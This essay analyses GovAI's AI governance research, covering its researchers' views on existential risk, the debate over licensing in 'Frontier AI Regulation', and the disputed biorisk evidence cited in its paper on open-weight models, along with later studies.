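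GovAI's 2023 agenda concentrated on the most powerful models and left discrimination and misinformation mostly to others. That seems a reasonable choice for an institute with a few dozen people. It would be more worrying if Open Philanthropy, the main funder, supported only institutes that made the same choice. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concerns about catastrophe, but he gave no breakdown.

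### What do GovAI's researchers believe?

A count of titles will understate how much existential risk motivated GovAI's work if its researchers played down that concern in their papers. In July 2023 a reviewer on an AI safety forum complained that GovAI and its co-authors had been too timid in a paper on regulating frontier AI. The reviewer thought they clearly cared about existential risk but had toned it down, writing about risks to "public safety" and AI "evading human control" without saying that everyone might die.

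Markus Anderljung, the paper's lead author, replied that including many authors from different organisations often weakens the recommendations, but that he thought the wider coalition was worth it. He personally favoured stronger versions of the paper's proposals. His reply explains why the policies were mild, but not whether the authors also agreed to keep extinction out of the text. The 24 authors came from universities, companies and non-profits, and they may simply have disagreed about extinction.

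GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, has publicly doubted some of the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) argued for "measured skepticism" about what AI's importance should mean for people's priorities. Two years later he gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) asked him about the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then ran the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI's home at Oxford. They discussed the "brain in a box" scenario, in which one extremely capable system appears with little warning, and what follows if progress is smoother. Garfinkel also doubted that people can reliably steer a transformative technology for the benefit of the distant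 future. For instance, it is hard to say what anyone could usefully have done at the dawn of agriculture.

AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) includes both the talk and the interview. That title is too strong for the talk, since doubting particular arguments for a risk is different from denying the risk. Some people who took the risk seriously welcomed the criticism. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* said that the case for existential risk had "no good critics" and needed strengthening.

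Garfinkel's doubts make it hard to portray him as having uncritically accepted the movement's views on AI. They are much weaker evidence about GovAI's agenda, because he expressed them before he became director, and the 2023 list, which concentrates on advanced models, dates from his time in charge. In his introduction to the report for 2025, he described the harms to guard against as "ranging from economic dislocation to threats to national security" and did not mention human extinction.

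## Did GovAI's proposals favour large AI companies or rest on weak evidence?

In 2023 two critics challenged papers led by GovAI researchers, which that year's press articles did not do. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, argued that a plan to regulate the most advanced AI models would hand power to a few companies. A pseudonymous writer on an AI safety forum checked the sources for a paper on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The writer concluded that the sources gave no good evidence about biological weapons.

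### What "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It gave three reasons why rules on how people use AI would not be enough: developers may not discover everything a model can do until after its release, safeguards against misuse can fail, and a copied or stolen model can reach criminals and hostile governments.

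The white paper proposed that governments help develop safety standards, which would include risk assessments, outside testing and monitoring after release. Developers would report to regulators on the models they were building, and the law would protect whistleblowers. To make companies comply, governments could start with voluntary certification, which the white paper called insufficient on its own. They could then let a regulator fine companies or bar them from the market, or require licences.

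Licensing requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models. Anderljung and colleagues backed it conditionally, writing that it was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where other approaches looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 could be excessive. They compared a licence to release a model with the approval of a new drug, and a licence to develop one with the certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States.

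The forum reviewer who found this paper timid about extinction also thought it half-hearted about licensing. Markus Anderljung replied that he personally thought governments would need something like licensing for releases and ideally for the training of particularly risky models. He added that cloud companies might have to check that their largest customers held a licence. Objections to licensing therefore apply more clearly to his personal view than to the paper he signed.

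### Howard's objection

Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer that can't send a blackmail note. A rule requiring models to be safe would therefore keep the full models from the public, who would get only restricted services such as ChatGPT. The companies holding the full models could study them, retrain them and use them to build better ones, which would increase their lead. Howard argues that if AI became as powerful as supporters of regulation feared, this imbalance would itself be dangerous.

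He argued that licensing would make it worse because newcomers would need permission to compete with the leaders. The board granting permission would be an obvious target for regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

He also thought enforcement would require mass surveillance, since people can pool ordinary gaming computers over the internet to train a model. He preferred to regulate the use of AI by making people liable for the harm they do with it, requiring them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and securing places such as chemical laboratories.

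The surveillance argument is the weaker of the two. Anderljung and colleagues assumed that frontier models would keep needing very large resources. They wrote that if millions of people could build such models, regulators might have to concentrate on use and on defences instead. One of them, Yonadav Shavit, had called policing personal computers ethically unacceptable, in a passage Howard quotes. Howard could still answer that a rule that ignores home computers will fail once they are powerful enough.

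Howard's worry about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. The white paper lists it as a possible side effect in a short paragraph near the end, and suggests action against abuses of market dominance. One of its lead authors later agreed that they should have said more, but pointed out that several of them had written about the danger elsewhere. This author also recalled a webinar at which they asked Howard whether he would still favour open release if an AI system were more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard replied that AI is not like an atom bomb, which leaves open what to do if he is wrong. Supporters of licensing likewise need to say what should be done if the danger was exaggerated and the concentration of power was real.

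In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a follow-up article for the website Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) responded to the idea of regulating only how AI is used. They wrote that many harmful uses of AI are already crimes and that governments can do more to prevent them. But they thought the riskiest AI systems needed to be regulated like aircraft, because aviation regulators approve new aircraft as well as deciding who may fly them.

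### Who would bear the costs?

Deborah Raji made a similar objection in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, though she was discussing a Senate licensing plan and experts funded by Open Philanthropy, not GovAI's paper. She said only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Open Philanthropy's Mike Levine replied that rules for frontier models would put costs specifically on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because the rules would not cover their less dangerous systems.

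Levine and Raji seem to have had different companies in mind. A start-up that trains a small model, or builds a product on someone else's, would escape the rules, as Levine says. But a company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have to pay for testing, security and paperwork before it had much revenue. If compliance cost $10 million per model, it would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 10% to the cost of a $100 million one. The leaders could pay more in total than anyone else and still gain an advantage over their closest challengers.

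Anderljung and Korinek accepted much of this. They expected the rules to affect only a handful of rich companies, since the computing power for a frontier model would soon cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But they also thought the market might become more concentrated, and as a remedy they proposed subsidising smaller developers and using antitrust powers. A legislature could easily pass the licensing rules without the subsidies.

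Levine's exemption for smaller developers also depends on where regulators set the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested, as one option, covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, perhaps more than anyone had used by then. They also said regulators might lower the threshold as training became more efficient, and might attach minimal conditions to the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of that amount. Either change would cover developers much smaller than OpenAI.

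Meta might have been one of the companies worst affected by the proposals, despite its size. The white paper recommended that developers be able to withdraw a model at short notice, for example by not releasing its weights until doing so appeared safe. OpenAI and Anthropic could withdraw their models because customers used them through the companies' own systems. Meta could not recall copies of its Llama 2 model, whose weights it had released that July. The proposals favoured closed developers over open ones more clearly than they favoured large developers over small ones.

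### Does company co-authorship show regulatory capture?

Eight of the white paper's 24 authors listed an AI company or its research lab as an affiliation: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere. Shavit contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI. Two of the three people the paper credits with a significant part in the writing and research, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. Howard drew attention to such ties, and to authors at organisations funded by investors in the same companies. The companies were therefore closely involved, though according to a note in the paper, listing an author does not imply their employer's endorsement.

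Anderljung told the forum reviewer that the author list was long because he wanted a broad coalition and because he thought loud calls for regulation from industry could backfire if people suspected ulterior motives. This is a sensible reason to include academics and non-profits. It also means that GovAI's name may have made a proposal co-written by OpenAI employees look more independent than it would have coming from OpenAI alone.

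Company authors might have pushed for strict rules that shut out rivals, as Howard and Raji feared, or for weak rules that cost them little. Anderljung's remark that large groups of authors tend to produce weaker recommendations fits the second possibility better, although he didn't say who had wanted what. Neither kind of influence is obvious in the text, which describes self-regulation as insufficient and calls for outside testing and penalties. It also suggests guarding against capture, for instance by making officials wait before they take jobs at the companies they regulated.

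The leading companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was one of the companies that Raji expected to benefit.

The leaders have since come closer to agreeing. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier models. All three wanted independent testing before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access. Their support makes it harder to argue that frontier rules mainly hurt the leading companies, but executives could back such a plan because they fear the technology or because they fear competition. Similarly, the 2023 co-authorship shows that companies had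 a say in GovAI's proposal, which is a reason to read it sceptically, but calling it capture would require some sign that they changed the proposal to suit themselves.

### The paper on open-weight models

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), led by Elizabeth Seger of GovAI, had 22 authors, none of whom listed an AI developer as an affiliation. They accepted that open release had so far done much more good than harm for most software and AI, by letting outsiders inspect systems, speeding up progress and spreading control. They expected this to change soon for some highly capable models. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards or train it further for harmful purposes, and the developer cannot take the model back.

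They made five recommendations:

- Developers and governments should recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first.
- Developers should base the decision on rigorous risk assessments, which must consider how others might modify the model.
- Developers should consider alternatives, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access.
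- Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on which parts of a model people can safely release.
- Governments should oversee open models and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through liability law, fines or licensing.

This falls well short of banning open-weight models, but it would still leave the most capable models under their developers' control, which is the outcome Howard warned about. The recommendations also depend on how likely the extreme risks are, and biological weapons were one of the main examples of those risks.

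### The dispute over its citations

In late 2023 the pseudonymous critic followed every citation on biological risk that they could find in the paper, then posted a long essay discussing eight of the cited sources and a ninth that appeared while they were writing. The critic expected good evidence to show that an AI model gives people something they cannot easily get from a search engine or a textbook, and that a lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If the hard part is equipment or laboratory skill, the critic reasoned, a model that explains the theory adds little.

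The critic judged that none of the eight passed. Two papers on AI systems for chemistry and a statement from a biosecurity meeting were background. Another three reported the tests or opinions of OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic thought Anthropic's evidence was the best of the set. Experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and the company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with internet access alone, though only slightly for now. But Anthropic did not publish the data behind this conclusion.

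The last two dealt directly with language models and biological misuse. One was an overview that described the risks as still largely speculative. The other, which policy papers often cited, was an exercise in which groups of students without advanced scientific training asked chatbots for information relevant to causing a pandemic and received some. No control group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. The ninth source, a larger study by some of the same researchers, also lacked such a control group.

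The critic also pointed out that Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder, had given about $1.4 million to the group behind the student exercise, half a million dollars to the think tank behind the meeting, and $77,000 to the overview's author. The critic suggested that either the foundation had wanted to learn the truth and nobody noticed the missing control groups, or it had paid for citations to support a conclusion it already held.

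By this count, three of the eight sources came from grantees. That is fewer than the essay's charge about funding might suggest, but the three include both works on language models and biological misuse, which mattered most. Against the second explanation, a commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, GovAI's former home. A researcher there had written a paper, cited in the essay, arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. So the foundation's grantees did not always reach the same conclusion. But the citations the critic found in GovAI's work do not include that paper, which GovAI should have cited because it bears directly on the question.

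One of several people who replied under the essay pointed to a footnote in which Seger and her co-authors said they did not claim existing models were already too risky, and made no prediction about the next generation. The critic conceded paying too little attention to the difference between present and future models, but thought the paper exploited that difference by making factual claims about models that might be far off while giving policy advice for now or soon. This objection is partly fair. Assessing a model before releasing it makes sense even if the danger is uncertain, but the stronger claim that some models "likely to emerge in the near future" could be too risky needs evidence about how soon such models will emerge.

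One of the paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biological literature and of how strongly the paper had presented its case. An employee of the group behind the student exercise agreed that none of the cited papers showed that current models increased the risk, and hoped for a version of the later study with a control group. The employee added that biosecurity researchers often withhold their best evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. The critic replied that people who want laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning they do show, and should pay trusted opponents to check it.

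An employee of another research group that Open Philanthropy supported said that in a year and a half they had known the foundation to request specific work only once. This is some evidence that it didn't commission a conclusion, but it could still have introduced a milder bias by choosing to support people who already shared its concerns.

### What later evidence changed

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), which GovAI's Luca Righetti co-wrote, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* calls it the largest study of expert views on the subject. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language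 models gained several abilities. Models already had one of these abilities, as they matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

The estimate fell to 0.4% with both safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. This partly supports Seger's group, because people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But screening would still work against those people, and the 0.4% estimate is for both measures together.

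These percentages are opinions about a hypothetical case. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) acknowledges how little anyone knows. His range for the yearly risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic without more capable AI extends to 1.4%. That is higher than his central estimate of 1% for the risk if AI passes certain thresholds. He defines one threshold by the result of a randomised trial, the kind of comparison the student exercise lacked.

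RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, arguing that three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, could already guide a motivated user. It also disputes that unwritten laboratory skill is a strong barrier, which answers the critic's second test. The evidence, which consists of conversations with the models and historical cases, suggests that the models can give accurate guidance. It does not show how much better a user would do with them than with the internet.

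A trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, did make that comparison by giving novices laboratory tasks and letting only some of them use language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the models helped less than most forecasters had expected. In the group with internet access alone, 7% succeeded at three core tasks, compared with a median forecast of 12%. The low success rate suggests that practical work remains an obstacle for beginners, as the critic suspected. It does not show how much newer models would help, or how they would affect people who already have some training.

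The concern about future models is therefore better supported than it was in 2023, but the size of the danger is still disputed. In GovAI's report for 2025, Garfinkel listed whether AI makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier among the "live debates". That year, GovAI researchers also proposed a standard for reporting how companies test their models for chemical and biological capabilities. If companies followed it, outsiders would have less need to take conclusions like Anthropic's on trust.

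None of this fixes the 2023 citations. A reader who checked the sources would not have found the support that the paper implied. The paper may have been right about where AI was heading even though its sources did not show it. But policymakers in 2023 could not wait for the trials and forecasts of later years, and they needed to know that the case for restricting open models still rested largely on expert judgement.
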